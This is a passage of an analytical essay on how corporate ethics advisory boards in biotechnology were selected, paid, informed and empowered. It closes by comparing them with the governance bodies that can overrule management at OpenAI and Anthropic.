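Research on doctors is the main reason to doubt people who say a small payment could not affect them. BioEdge's *Should bioethicists accept industry funding?* reports on a 2005 Lancet article by Elliott, which says that doctors who accept a drug company's gifts are more likely to prescribe its drugs, even if they don't believe the gifts have influenced them. Disclosing the gifts has not removed the bias. So the member who thought nobody could be bought for $200 a day may have been right about bribery but underestimated the goodwill that a modest payment can create.

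The comparison is imperfect because a doctor writes thousands of prescriptions, often choosing between similar drugs, so a slight preference can show up in the totals. An ethics board may give only a few pieces of advice a year. Companies may also give more gifts to doctors who already favour their products, which would make the gifts seem more influential than they are. Even so, some health systems have treated such payments as a matter for rules rather than individual conscience. *Compensation to Health Care Professionals from Pharma* (2006), from the VHA, the US health system for military veterans, recommended a national policy on VHA staff's paid work for industry.

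Commercial IRBs are a closer parallel, because they review research for the companies that pay them. According to Elliott, in 2001 they typically charged about $1,200 to review a study, and most paid their members. The lawyer Trudo Lemmens told him nothing prevented a company from looking for the most lenient board.

In a 2009 undercover test by the Government Accountability Office, one of three commercial boards approved a study of a fictitious device. A real company would have needed only that one approval, which suggests that a company might not have to search long for a board that will approve its study.

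The test shows less about the effect of pay. The two boards that rejected the study also depended on fees, and the investigators did not try the same trick on unpaid university boards, so the careless board's failure may have had nothing to do with pay. Elliott himself conceded in 2001 that there was no evidence that commercial boards did worse than ordinary ones.

Elliott's own experience shows how dependent an ordinary board can be. He once sat on the IRB of a psychiatric hospital, where he and some colleagues objected to trials that gave placebos to severely depressed or psychotic patients who could have had effective drugs. Many of the other members ran such trials for drug companies or worked under psychiatrists who did. The board kept approving many of the trials, and the hospital's administrators eventually dissolved it and appointed a new one. This is one side's account of a heated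 dispute, but if it is accurate, the board's legal power to veto trials did not protect its members from removal.

### What disclosure can cure

An adviser can therefore depend on a company in four ways: the company selects, pays and can remove the adviser, and the adviser may already share the company's beliefs. An AI lab's trustees and auditors can depend on the lab in the same ways. Most of the reformers of 2002 wanted disclosure, which helps with some of these problems much more than others.

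Disclosure helps most with pay. Readers can discount an opinion if they know who paid for it and how much. Elliott complained that journals did not distinguish an author who had received a hundred dollars from one who had received hundreds of thousands. Without reliable disclosure, outsiders cannot tell how common such payments are. In a 2008 study that Brian discusses, Sharp and colleagues found that only 5 of 460 bioethics research articles acknowledged industry funding, and they took this as evidence that companies had not captured the field. But the study relied on what authors had volunteered, and it left out articles that argue about right and wrong, which make up most of bioethics. The National Academies describe the same difficulty with guidelines for treating patients, whose authors often do not reveal who funded them.

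Disclosing a fee does not make the adviser less grateful for it. Elliott feared disclosure would make matters worse, and wrote in the London Review of Books that disclosure forms would make the payments "seem like business as usual". Declining the fee, or having someone other than the company set and pay it, addresses the problem more directly.

If a company publishes its board members' names and known views, outsiders can see whom it left out. Google's critics needed only the list of names to start their campaign. But a company can openly appoint eight people who agree with it, and the board will still hear only one side. To prevent this, the company has to let someone else fill some of the seats. Axon partly did this by letting its first board members suggest others.

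Disclosure can make removing an adviser embarrassing, but it cannot prevent the removal. DeepMind's health reviewers published annual reports, and the company closed their panel anyway. Lemmens noted that members of commercial institutional review boards usually had no fixed term, so the board could drop anyone who objected too often. A fixed term protects a member as long as the company cannot dissolve the whole board.

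Shared belief is the hardest threat to independence to remove, partly because it is often nothing to be ashamed of. Advanced Cell Technology's advisers wrote openly in favour of stem cell research. One of them told Brian that they had joined with a bias "in favor of the mission of the company", and thought that declining payment at least removed money as an influence. Disclosing such a bias helps readers weigh the adviser's advice more accurately, but it doesn't change the advice the company receives.

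## Can an advisory board stop a company?

Michael West wanted Advanced Cell Technology's ethics advisory board to have a veto over its research. "If there's something wrong with what we're doing, we shouldn't be doing it!" he told Brian. By his account, the company's lawyers said a veto would be "illegal, or a breach of fiduciary duty or something", because the company had to put its shareholders before an ethics board. He settled for giving members what he called the "power of the pen". They could attend meetings, see anything they asked for except confidential scientific data, and denounce the company in the New York Times if they disagreed with it.

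If the lawyers were right, even a willing chief executive could not give outsiders the final decision. West recalled their advice vaguely, about ten years later, and the advice as he reported it was partly right.

### Testing the lawyers' advice

Advanced Cell Technology's *Merger Agreement* (2004) describes the company as a Delaware corporation. If it was already one when West asked for advice, Delaware law would have determined whether an advisory board could stop it. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the directors manage a company's business or direct the people who do. They can delegate their powers to a committee, but only one made up of directors, so West could not have given a panel of outside ethicists that role.

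The courts have also limited how far directors can sign their powers away. In the leading recent case, the investment bank Moelis & Company had signed a contract with its founder, Ken Moelis, the day before it sold shares to the public in 2014. The contract required his approval for 18 kinds of decision, from adopting a budget to liquidating the company. In 2024 a Delaware court struck down most of the terms that a shareholder had challenged. *Chancery Rejects Validity of "New Wave" Stockholder Agreement Terms* (Ongun, Whoriskey and Sattler, 2024) explains that the court applied an old test of whether an arrangement removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own judgment. If a company did little besides experiments, a contract giving ethicists a veto over every experiment would probably have failed the same test.

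But the rule that directors manage the company has an exception, which West's lawyers either overlooked or failed to explain to him. A company's charter can give some of the directors' powers to other people. With its shareholders' consent, Advanced Cell Technology could in principle have written an ethics veto into its charter. However, the statute transfers the directors' duties along with their powers, so ethicists who exercised a director's power might have owed shareholders the same loyalty a director does. That would have partly defeated the purpose of asking outsiders.

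A company can also create a special class of shares whose holders elect one or more directors. The charter can give those directors extra votes, and the other shareholders cannot remove them without cause. Ongun and colleagues note that the court in the Moelis case mentioned a "golden share" of this kind as a lawful alternative to the founder's contract. Anthropic's trust uses such shares to elect directors. Electing ethicists this way would have protected them from dismissal much better than any of the biotechnology boards did. It would also have made them directors, with a fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders.

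Contracts have become a more promising route since 2024, when the legislature responded to the Moelis ruling. Delaware General Assembly's *DE SB313* allows a company to agree not to take certain actions without the consent of "one or more persons or bodies", provided the agreement does not contradict its charter. The new law authorises such agreements despite the rule that directors manage the company, according to an opinion from the Delaware Courts. More than 50 law professors had objected that the law would let directors "unilaterally contract away their powers without any shareholder input", according to Stradley's *Delaware Legislature Adopts Controversial DGCL Amendments*. That power would help an executive like West, who could bind the company without first persuading all its investors. But the law covers contracts with shareholders, so the ethicists would need a shareholder willing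 to make the agreement and, probably, to go to court if the company broke it.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling in January 2026 without deciding whether the founder's contract was proper. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) reports that the challenger sued too late, after nine years. The court allowed the defence of delay because the same terms would have been lawful in the charter. The judges thus confirmed that a charter can contain approval rights as sweeping as Moelis's, which makes it hard to argue that a veto for an ethics board is illegal in itself.

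### Public benefit corporations

In 2013, too late for West to use it, Delaware created another option, the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects.

In July 2026, a Delaware court ruled for the first time on what directors of a public benefit corporation owe shareholders when control of the company changes hands. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the case, which concerned MPower, a company that lends money to international students. MPower was running out of cash and accepted a rescue that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for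 a better deal. The court dismissed the suit. Directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price when they sell control, but the court held that this rule cannot apply to directors who are legally required to weigh other interests too.

The form therefore gives directors more freedom to put ethics ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director's balancing decision satisfies the duty to shareholders if it is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. Directors owe no separate duty to the people the public purpose is meant to benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. If Advanced Cell Technology had been a public benefit corporation, an egg donor who thought it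 had ignored its ethicists could not have sued on that ground.

West could follow his board's advice without giving it a veto. Directors of an ordinary company may consider other people's interests when doing so also serves the shareholders, and avoiding a scandal in the Senate would easily have qualified. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with care. Fiduciary duty left the company free to drop an experiment every time the ethicists asked, and at most made it difficult for the company to give up its right to refuse.

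West's investors were probably a bigger obstacle than the law. They had put money into a company with few assets besides its research, and a majority of a small panel could have ended that research. West told Brian that if the panel objected to one programme, "there are other things to do", but investors who had paid for that programme might have disagreed.

### Committees with outside backing

One committee did have the power to stop Advanced Cell Technology's experiments. Massachusetts law required the company to get approval from an institutional review board (IRB) for the embryo research it published in 2006. This veto didn't conflict with the directors' fiduciary duty, because directors have to obey the law even when that costs shareholders money. The easiest way to give an ethics committee authority over a company is for someone outside the company to require the committee's approval.

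The National Academies tried to do this without legislation in 2005, when they proposed oversight committees for embryonic stem cell research. They had consulted people with experience of companies' own ethics boards. The workshop programme printed in their *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005) lists Laurie Zoloth, who had served on Geron's ethics advisory board, speaking on oversight, and the biotechnology trade association's policy chief speaking on industry's role in monitoring its own ethics.

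The guidelines divided the research into three groups. Scientists could do some laboratory work with existing cell lines after notifying the committee, but needed its approval to make new lines. The guidelines prohibited certain other experiments, such as growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Unlike Advanced Cell Technology's ethicists, the committee was supposed to be able to refuse.

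But the guidelines were voluntary, and a private company could ignore them without breaking federal law. They had the most force where someone with money or legal power adopted them. California's stem cell agency, which had $3 billion from state bonds to spend, made committee review a condition of its grants. This let it bind private laboratories that took its money, even if federal funding rules did not reach them.

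### How a stopping rule works

Drug companies regularly let data monitoring committees halt their most valuable projects. These small groups of doctors and statisticians examine the results of a clinical trial while it is still running. In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new drug, and the company does not see how those patients compare with the rest. The committee does, so it can detect a danger before anyone else. The company usually appoints and pays the members, who can only recommend that it stop the trial, so they have no more formal authority than West's ethicists had.

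The committees that monitor drug trials do have a rule that everyone accepted before the results came in. Suppose half the patients in a trial get a new drug, the other half get a placebo, and the committee plans its first review after 20 patients have died. If the drug has no effect on survival, each death is equally likely to occur in either group, so a split of 12 and 8 would not be unusual. The company and the committee agree in advance that the committee will recommend stopping if at least 15 of the 20 deaths are in the drug group. That would happen about 2% of the time if the drug had no effect on survival, and about 62% of the time if it tripled the death rate.

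The committee would miss the tripled death rate in the other 38% of cases, so it needs to review the data again later. But each extra review raises the risk of a false alarm. If a committee reviews the data five times and accepts a 5% risk each time, its overall risk is about 14%. Statisticians therefore often demand stronger evidence at the early reviews. Committees also treat the limits as guides, and may recommend stopping sooner if the deaths look suspicious for some other reason.

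It matters to agree in advance on the number of deaths that would stop a trial, because it is very hard to agree on one afterwards. A company that has spent years on a drug can find reasons why 15 deaths are not enough. In December 2006, the committee monitoring Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, found that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The trial had about 15,000 patients. Pfizer had spent around $800 million on torcetrapib, but it stopped the trial and abandoned the drug.

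The committee clearly mattered, since Pfizer had not known about the difference in deaths. But the committee's advice was powerful partly because other people could enforce it. Pfizer was not free to ignore the advice the way Advanced Cell Technology was. A company that continued a trial after such a warning would have to answer to the IRBs and the Food and Drug Administration, which can halt the trial, and later perhaps to the families of patients who died.

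Ethics boards can seldom copy the rule itself, because it depends on a harm that people can count, and nobody could set a numerical limit for disrespect to an embryo. The closest equivalent at Advanced Cell Technology was the requirement to dispose of every embryo by day 13, which the ethicists wrote before the experiments began. As with the original rule, nobody could reinterpret it once an embryo was growing well, but no regulator backed it.

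### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has promised to obey an outside Oversight Board's rulings on whether particular posts should stay up on Facebook and Instagram, unless doing so would break the law. The board may also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but Meta only has to respond to these publicly. In 2019, Meta committed $130 million to a trust to fund the board, which began taking cases the next year. The trust pays the board's members, and its trustees may not remove them because of how they decide cases.

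In June 2023, the board ruled on a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. It overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up and recommended that Meta suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as the ruling required. The recommendation was not binding, and Meta refused to suspend the accounts, which had millions of followers.

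Losing these cases does Meta little harm, because the board decides dozens of them a year while Meta's moderators and software deal with millions of posts. The board does not control Meta's larger decisions. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised how Meta had made the changes but could not reverse them.

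The board was still operating in 2026, and in January it took its first case on whether Meta had been right to ban a user permanently. This is a broader question than whether to remove a post, but it still concerns only one user. Meta cannot overrule the board on a post, but it could weaken the board by declining to fund it, because the trust needs more money from time to time and Meta has provided it.

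Giving a board a veto may also discourage people from consulting it. At Eli Lilly, Donald Therasse thought researchers brought their questions to the bioethics committee because it was "non-threatening". He added that people generally don't feel good about rejecting an ethics committee's advice. Members of Advanced Cell Technology's board told Brian that the company's scientists listened because they trusted the board. This is a good reason to keep a consultation service advisory when its users come voluntarily and want help, but a weaker one when the company badly wants to go ahead, because it may then decide that rejecting the advice is worth the discomfort.

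### The power of the pen

West thought the freedom to criticise was nearly as good as a veto. He told Brian that it was "incredible power" when a company had public shareholders. The threat of public criticism was easier to create than a charter amendment, and it did not require the directors to give up anything. But it works only if members know what the company is doing, are willing to attack it, and can find an audience that cares.

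Advanced Cell Technology's advisory board members were poorly placed on the first two counts. Brian points out that they would have little to write about if the company did not tell them about its research. They had also joined because they wanted that research to succeed, and a public attack would have helped its opponents. When they wrote about the company in 2002, they mainly defended their work there. By the time of Brian's study, they had published little about it for more than five years except an occasional opinion piece.

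One member told Brian that it did not matter whether the public found the board credible, because the board worked for the company. That is a reasonable view of an adviser's job, but a member's public criticism is much less of a threat to the company if readers don't believe it. Zoloth took the opposite view. She told Brian that a company's ethics board could work if its members were prepared to leave at any point and to make their disagreements public.

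Resigning gives a member's criticism more weight, because the member gives something up to make it. It also ends the member's access to the company, so each person can usually do it only once. Glenn McGee's resignation helped bring West before a Senate committee to explain himself, but the company kept its other ethicists and continued its research. A group can do more. Axon paused its Taser drone project after nine members resigned over it, but those members had no leverage over the company once they had left. Threatening to resign may be more useful than resigning, since members can repeat the threat for as long as managers believe it.

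None of this would have worked at SmithKline Beecham, which never announced that it had an ethics board. A member who resigned in protest would first have had to explain that the board existed. Because the board was secret, its members had no way to put pressure on anyone above George Poste, the executive who had appointed them.

### Losing a sponsor

Poste's board had most of its influence through him. One member told Brian that if the board helped form Poste's views, "it would have whatever influence he had within the company". The member did not have the impression that other executives were waiting for its comments. West played a similar part at Advanced Cell Technology, where the consent process delayed the work only because he could ignore colleagues who objected.

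Brian borrows the term "decoupled" from management research to describe a board cut off from a company's decisions. An integrated ethics programme, by contrast, affects everyday decisions, and its staff deal regularly with other departments and have their trust. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999), in *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance*, used a survey and company records to test ideas about what leads to each kind of programme. They found general support for the theory that outside pressure encourages programmes that are easy to decouple, while commitment from top managers can encourage both kinds.

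Their second finding is a warning against relying on an enthusiastic founder. Poste was as committed as any executive in Brian's study, yet the board he designed had no connection to the company's research decisions. The first finding also fits Brian's cases, since all three companies faced or expected a public controversy when they set up their boards. A company under pressure needs an ethics board quickly, but can put off deciding what the board may interfere with.

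Both boards declined when their sponsors left. SmithKline Beecham's ended when Poste departed during the merger that created GlaxoSmithKline. A few years later, GlaxoSmithKline started an ethics board under its chief medical officer, but it stopped meeting after he retired. At Advanced Cell Technology, the board continued under West's successors, but it met less often and was less involved in the research. Its members could call meetings themselves but usually waited for the company to do so.

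The boards may have declined for reasons other than the loss of a sponsor. SmithKline Beecham's merger might have ended its board even if Poste had stayed. Advanced Cell Technology was often close to running out of money, and one member said the board could meet when a private investor put in $10 million. The ethicists had also settled the hardest questions about egg donors early on, and a member told Brian that in practice few real ethical decisions were left. Some of the decline may therefore have happened because the work was finished, but that does not explain why later managers stopped discussing studies with the board before starting them.

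Eli Lilly's committee, by contrast, became much busier after the new chief medical officer, Tim Garnett, passed the chair to Therasse. Before that, its early enthusiasm had waned, and by 2008 it was meeting irregularly. Garnett told Brian that an ethics committee for a company of Lilly's size could not be "something that is on top of the rest of your role", so he made the committee a defined part of Therasse's responsibilities.

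Like the other boards' decline, the revival depended on a sponsor, but Garnett and Therasse also left the committee with staff, allotted working time and a procedure that employees knew how to use. The bioethicist they hired, Luann Van Campen, had left Lilly by 2021, but the programme was still running in 2026. One of the committee's outside members told Brian that it could even set company policy in some areas. The member said the chief executive could reject a policy, but would probably ask the committee to reconsider instead. However, Lilly has had less reason to sideline its ethicists than Advanced Cell Technology had, because they mostly advise on how to run trials and have never been in charge of a question on which the whole company depended.

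## What were the boards told, and what was the public told?

Most ethics advisory boards learned about a company's work only from the people they were supposed to advise. At SmithKline Beecham, executives and scientists decided which subjects to raise. One member told Brian that he knew only five or six people at the company, so he could not judge how open it was. He did not think anyone had lied to him, but he doubted he was getting the whole story, and he was "confident we weren't being told" about commercially important research.

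Other members seem to have found this ignorance convenient. One was fairly sure he had never signed a confidentiality agreement. Another assumed he had, but said he was "never in possession of company secrets". Advisers who don't know company secrets can write and lecture freely, but they also can't warn anyone about plans the company hasn't disclosed to them.

Advanced Cell Technology's board started with much better access. When Michael West was chief executive, scientists discussed their ideas with the board before a study began. Later, members typically received a manuscript with their meeting papers when it was "either in press or about to be submitted". One member told Brian that the board by then had only a "tiny, tiny head start" on the public.

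The same member said that none of these studies had raised an ethical issue so far. That is only partly reassuring, because a finished manuscript may omit what the scientists told donors or which other methods they considered. The company usually decided when the board needed to meet, even though another member thought that scientists were "often opaque to the issues" and that the company could not have spotted the ethical problems on its own.

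A board member's right to speak is worth little if the information comes late, because advice becomes harder to follow as a project goes on. If a member objects to a consent form before the company recruits egg donors, the company can rewrite it and lose some time. After the women have donated, it is too late to explain the risks to them better. By the time the paper is in press, members can only change how the company describes the experiment or criticize the company in public.

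The day after the news embargo lifted, Glenn McGee discovered that Advanced Cell Technology was cloning a gaur. In a 2001 joint statement to the Senate Appropriations Committee, he and Arthur Caplan criticized the broader practice of deciding to do embryonic stem cell research and only then looking for experts and principles to support it. They said some private companies appeared to have done this. A company can do the same thing unintentionally if it consults its board after making the decision.

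### Craig Venter's bacterium and Craig Venter's genome

Two projects led by the geneticist Craig Venter show what early advice can and cannot do. Caplan was involved in both.

In the first case, Venter's team wanted to build a bacterium with a minimal genome, the smallest set of genes a cell needs to live. The team commissioned a group of bioethicists to review the idea, and the group published its conclusions in *Science* in December 1999. *Ethical Considerations in Synthesizing a Minimal Genome* (Cho, Magnus and colleagues) explained that scientists would be able to create organisms simply from knowing their genome sequences. The group found no fundamental moral objection, but raised questions it wanted people to consider before the technology went much further.

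The review came after the project had begun but before its most controversial step. Gibson (2010), writing for Venter's team, dates the work to 1995, when the team sequenced the bacterium with the fewest genes of any organism known to grow independently in the laboratory. The team announced the first synthetic cell only in May 2010. The team had assembled a bacterial genome from scratch and used it to reprogram an existing organism, according to Sanders's *In synthetic life, the can is as important as the Coke*.

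President Obama asked his bioethics commission to study the field on the day that paper appeared. The commission's report, *New Directions* (Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, 2010), came out in December, eleven years after the review that Venter's team had commissioned. It is unclear whether that early review changed anything the team did. But because it was published, anyone who disagreed with its reasoning had about ten years to argue against it.

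Celera, the company Venter founded to sequence the human genome, was much less open about whose DNA it used. Its advisers had endorsed the process for selecting the five donors, who were supposed to remain anonymous. While the company was still sequencing, Venter declined to comment on a rumour that he was one of them, Steinberg reported in *Venter Reveals Sequels to Sequencing*. In 2002 he revealed that the genome was largely his own.

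Venter said he had been curious. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Venter claims human genome is his own*, he had found that he carried a gene associated with Alzheimer's disease and problems processing fat, and had begun taking drugs to lower his fat levels. John Sulston, a leader of the rival public genome project, thought the news mattered little. Others were disappointed that the donors had not stayed anonymous.

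Caplan served on both Celera's scientific advisory board and its institutional review board, according to The Scientist's *Negotiating the Human Genome*. In *A life decoded*, a review of Venter's memoir, Caplan (2008) called Venter a friend and wrote that they had fought over synthetic life and over the samples used to map the genome. He did not say whether he knew whose DNA was in the samples.

Sulston was probably right that little harm resulted, since the genetic information Venter exposed was mostly his own. But approving a good procedure is not enough if advisers never learn whether the company followed it. Celera had a good reason for secrecy, which was to protect donors, but the secrecy also kept outsiders from checking how the company had chosen them. Celera could have asked an outsider to hold the donor list and confirm, without publishing any names, that the selection had followed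 the rules.

### How much outsiders could see

Boards differed just as widely in what they told the public. SmithKline Beecham's board was secret, while DeepMind's health reviewers published a report every year. Most other companies disclosed something in between, often the information that made them look best.

In July 2001, companies working on embryonic stem cells were citing their ethics boards as proof that they were behaving properly. When Elias asked Ronald Green, who chaired Advanced Cell Technology's board, for its written guidelines, Green gave him only a brief synopsis. Green also said that his power lay in being able to protest publicly if the company breached the guidelines, but that threat would have been more convincing if the public had known what the guidelines were.

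Elias's article gives two limits for destroying embryos: before they are 15 days old, and by day 13. The first may have been the outer limit and the second the working rule, but readers could not tell without seeing the document.

The refusal is hard to justify as protecting trade secrets, because the board published some of its rules soon afterwards. Scientific American's *The Ethical Considerations* disclosed that the board had set the payment for egg donors at $4,000, or about $40 an hour, which was roughly the average payment in New England for donating eggs to fertility patients. The figures imply about 100 hours of a donor's time. Readers could therefore ask whether that estimate was realistic, and whether $4,000 might tempt some women to ignore the risks.

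The members revealed more in *Overseeing Research on Therapeutic Cloning* (2002), their reply to critics in the Hastings Center Report, where they described their dispute with the company's lawyers over the consent form. Their account was useful because it showed how the company had responded to advice, but members writing in their own defence were unlikely to dwell on advice the company had rejected.

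West told Brian that he had always thought the minutes should be public, once managers had removed any scientific data, but he was not sure whether the company had ever published them. The company had not, although West had been its chief executive during the board's most active years.

In September 1999, DuPont's chairman promised to set up an independent panel to "guide and challenge us" in developing and selling biotechnology products. DuPont (2002) announced three new members, including an anthropologist, which brought the panel to seven. A later notice on SeedQuest, a seed industry news site, again called the panel independent. These announcements identified DuPont's advisers and the panel's purpose, but did not report any advice or company response. They are not enough evidence to group the panel with DeepMind's, although it is sometimes mentioned as a more open model.

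Eli Lilly's consultants on homeless trial volunteers agreed with the company on what they could publish before they started work, but they had to renegotiate while drafting their article because Lilly was worried about confidentiality. Their private report covered what Lilly's trial sites were doing wrong and how to correct it. The public learned that the consultants did not object in principle to recruiting homeless people, which was the conclusion most useful to Lilly, while the criticism stayed inside the company. The consultants may have believed everything in both documents, but readers of the article could not tell how much Lilly needed to fix.

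### The case for secrecy

Some of SmithKline Beecham's advisers thought secrecy protected them. One said a committee should not let the company state publicly that the committee exists, because the company could use such statements as propaganda. Another credited the company with staying quiet about what he called "maybe the most high-powered ethics board that ever was", though he also thought the company was "missing a trick".

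Keeping an ethics board secret does stop a company from using it to impress critics. But a company can avoid advertising its board and still let outsiders examine it. Brian notes that secrecy also spared SmithKline Beecham from having to defend the board's design.

Secrecy also affected people who had never heard of the board. One member often appeared on radio and television, and saw advising the company as part of his duty to use his knowledge for the public good. His audience probably did not know he advised it. Another member accepted the fee but felt uneasy about it, because he approved of genetic testing and feared people would say he had been paid to approve. Nobody could make that accusation while the board was secret, but his readers might reasonably have wanted to know about the fee before deciding how far to trust him.

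The secrecy continued after both the board and the company were gone. When Brian began her research, executives at first tried to stop her from interviewing board members without formal permission from the company's lawyers. She eventually got permission from GlaxoSmithKline with George Poste's help.

Brian is less hostile to secrecy than most critics of the industry. She points out that doctors, hospital ethics committees and IRBs all keep confidences, and that secrecy can protect people from discrimination. She thinks it becomes a problem when it hides wrongdoing or prevents people from making informed decisions. Drawing on the historian Michael Dennis, she suggests that scholars should spend less effort demanding access to companies and more on working out how hidden discussions affect the visible world. This is sensible advice for researchers who cannot get access. But her standard for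 when secrecy is a problem is hard to apply to companies, because outsiders cannot tell whether a secret is hiding wrongdoing until they know something about it.

Candour is a better reason for keeping some things private. If a transcript will appear online, a scientist may not admit to doubts about a project, and a board member may not try out an unpopular argument. Publication can also be dangerous, and another of Caplan's fights with Venter was over publishing the full genomes of harmful microbes. These reasons justify withholding transcripts and certain technical details, but not hiding the board's existence or its final advice.

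### What a company can publish without giving away secrets

Lilly told Brian that it did not publish its position papers on ethical questions because it did not want to give up a competitive advantage, though it shared its consultation method with universities and government agencies. The concern has some basis, since a rival could learn from a question about a placebo trial in children which drug Lilly was testing and where. But ethical advice rarely depends on the most valuable secrets. West said most ethicists don't care "what concentration of calcium you're using".

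A company can almost always publish who sits on its board, who chose them, how long they will serve and what other ties they have to the industry. It can also publish what it pays them. Advanced Cell Technology's rate of $200 a day became public, which gave critics a specific figure to argue about, but SmithKline Beecham's advisers would not tell Brian their fee even ten years later.

The questions a company puts to its board are more sensitive, but it can describe them in general terms or wait until the product is public. It should also publish the dates when each project began and when the board first heard about it. If Advanced Cell Technology had done this for every study, outsiders could have seen the board's access getting worse without learning anything about the company's cells.

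The board's advice can be published on the same schedule, along with any dissent. A short summary of the recommendation and the main reasons would usually be enough, and members should approve the wording so that managers cannot soften it. Members could still speak almost as freely, because the summary need not say who argued for what.

The company's response is the most useful item on the list, but even the advisers often don't know it. A third of the consultants in Mark Frankel's survey said they didn't. Frankel also surveyed companies, and ten of the eleven that replied said they had incorporated their consultants' advice into policy. None said it had gone unused. These answers do not contradict the consultants', who had not necessarily worked for those companies, and both samples were tiny. Frankel was a paid member of an ethics advisory group at Hoffmann-La Roche, and he told Brian that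 he did not know what the company did with the group's advice.

A company can respond briefly by stating whether it accepted each recommendation, what it changed and by when, and why it refused any. Merck KGaA came close to this when it reported its digital panel's warning about recorded meetings and the rule that followed. That disclosure probably gave competitors nothing useful.

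## Who can overrule the management of an AI lab today?

Two frontier AI labs have given legal power to bodies outside their management, whereas the biotechnology companies' ethics boards could only advise. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI and can dismiss the company's directors, and one of the foundation's committees can halt the release of a model. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. OpenAI's nonprofit once dismissed the chief executive, but he returned within five days.

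### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They could veto management's decisions, a power that Michael West's lawyers had told him he could not give his ethicists.

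In November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Altman, the chief executive: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They announced the decision on Friday, November 17. The only reason they gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and they offered no examples.

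The directors had the votes and the legal right to fire Altman, but they did not control the money, computing power and staff that OpenAI needed to keep operating. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company and supplied its computing power. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Sutskever, who now regretted his vote, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Late on November 21, the company announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

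The board's silence made all this worse. The board was asking employees to give up their chief executive, and perhaps a good deal of money, based on one sentence. In May 2024 Toner gave some reasons in public. She said that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes, that he had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Some employees might have hesitated if they had heard this on the first day, but it seems unlikely that most would have.

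OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the board's firing of Altman. According to the company's summary, the firm found that the board had acted within its discretion, that it had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

Axon's advisers had no legal power, but they stopped a product by threatening to leave. OpenAI's employees made the same threat and defeated the board, which had legal control of the company. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, and a rival will usually hire them at once, so a board that wants to overrule a lab's managers also has to persuade the lab's staff.

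Despite the crisis, a lab's board may still be able to overrule its managers on smaller decisions. The directors had chosen the most drastic step open to them, with no permanent successor ready. The employees' letter said the directors had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, which would not have reassured staff. Delaying one model by a month would be much less disruptive for them.

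In 2024 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Altman's dismissal came up again when the case went to trial in 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that three witnesses, including a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

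### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after both leaders of the company's long-term safety team, including Sutskever, had left. At first the committee, which included Altman, could only make recommendations. Altman left the committee that September, when it gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches (Fortune, 2024).

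Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. The Decoder lists the other members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. All four were OpenAI directors, so this was a board committee rather than an ethics advisory board. The committee and the full board shared the power to delay a release.

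The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and they could have challenged the plan in court, so OpenAI had to bargain with them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who criticised the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. Under the most important ones:

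- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can go as far as halting a release.
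- Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can observe the company's board meetings, and UNB reports that he has access to all safety-related information.
- The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker rights for its shares.

The second concession goes well beyond Delaware's ordinary rules for public benefit corporations, which require directors to balance the public purpose against profit. The fifth lets public officials object before the arrangement changes. None of the biotechnology companies' ethics boards had comparable protection.

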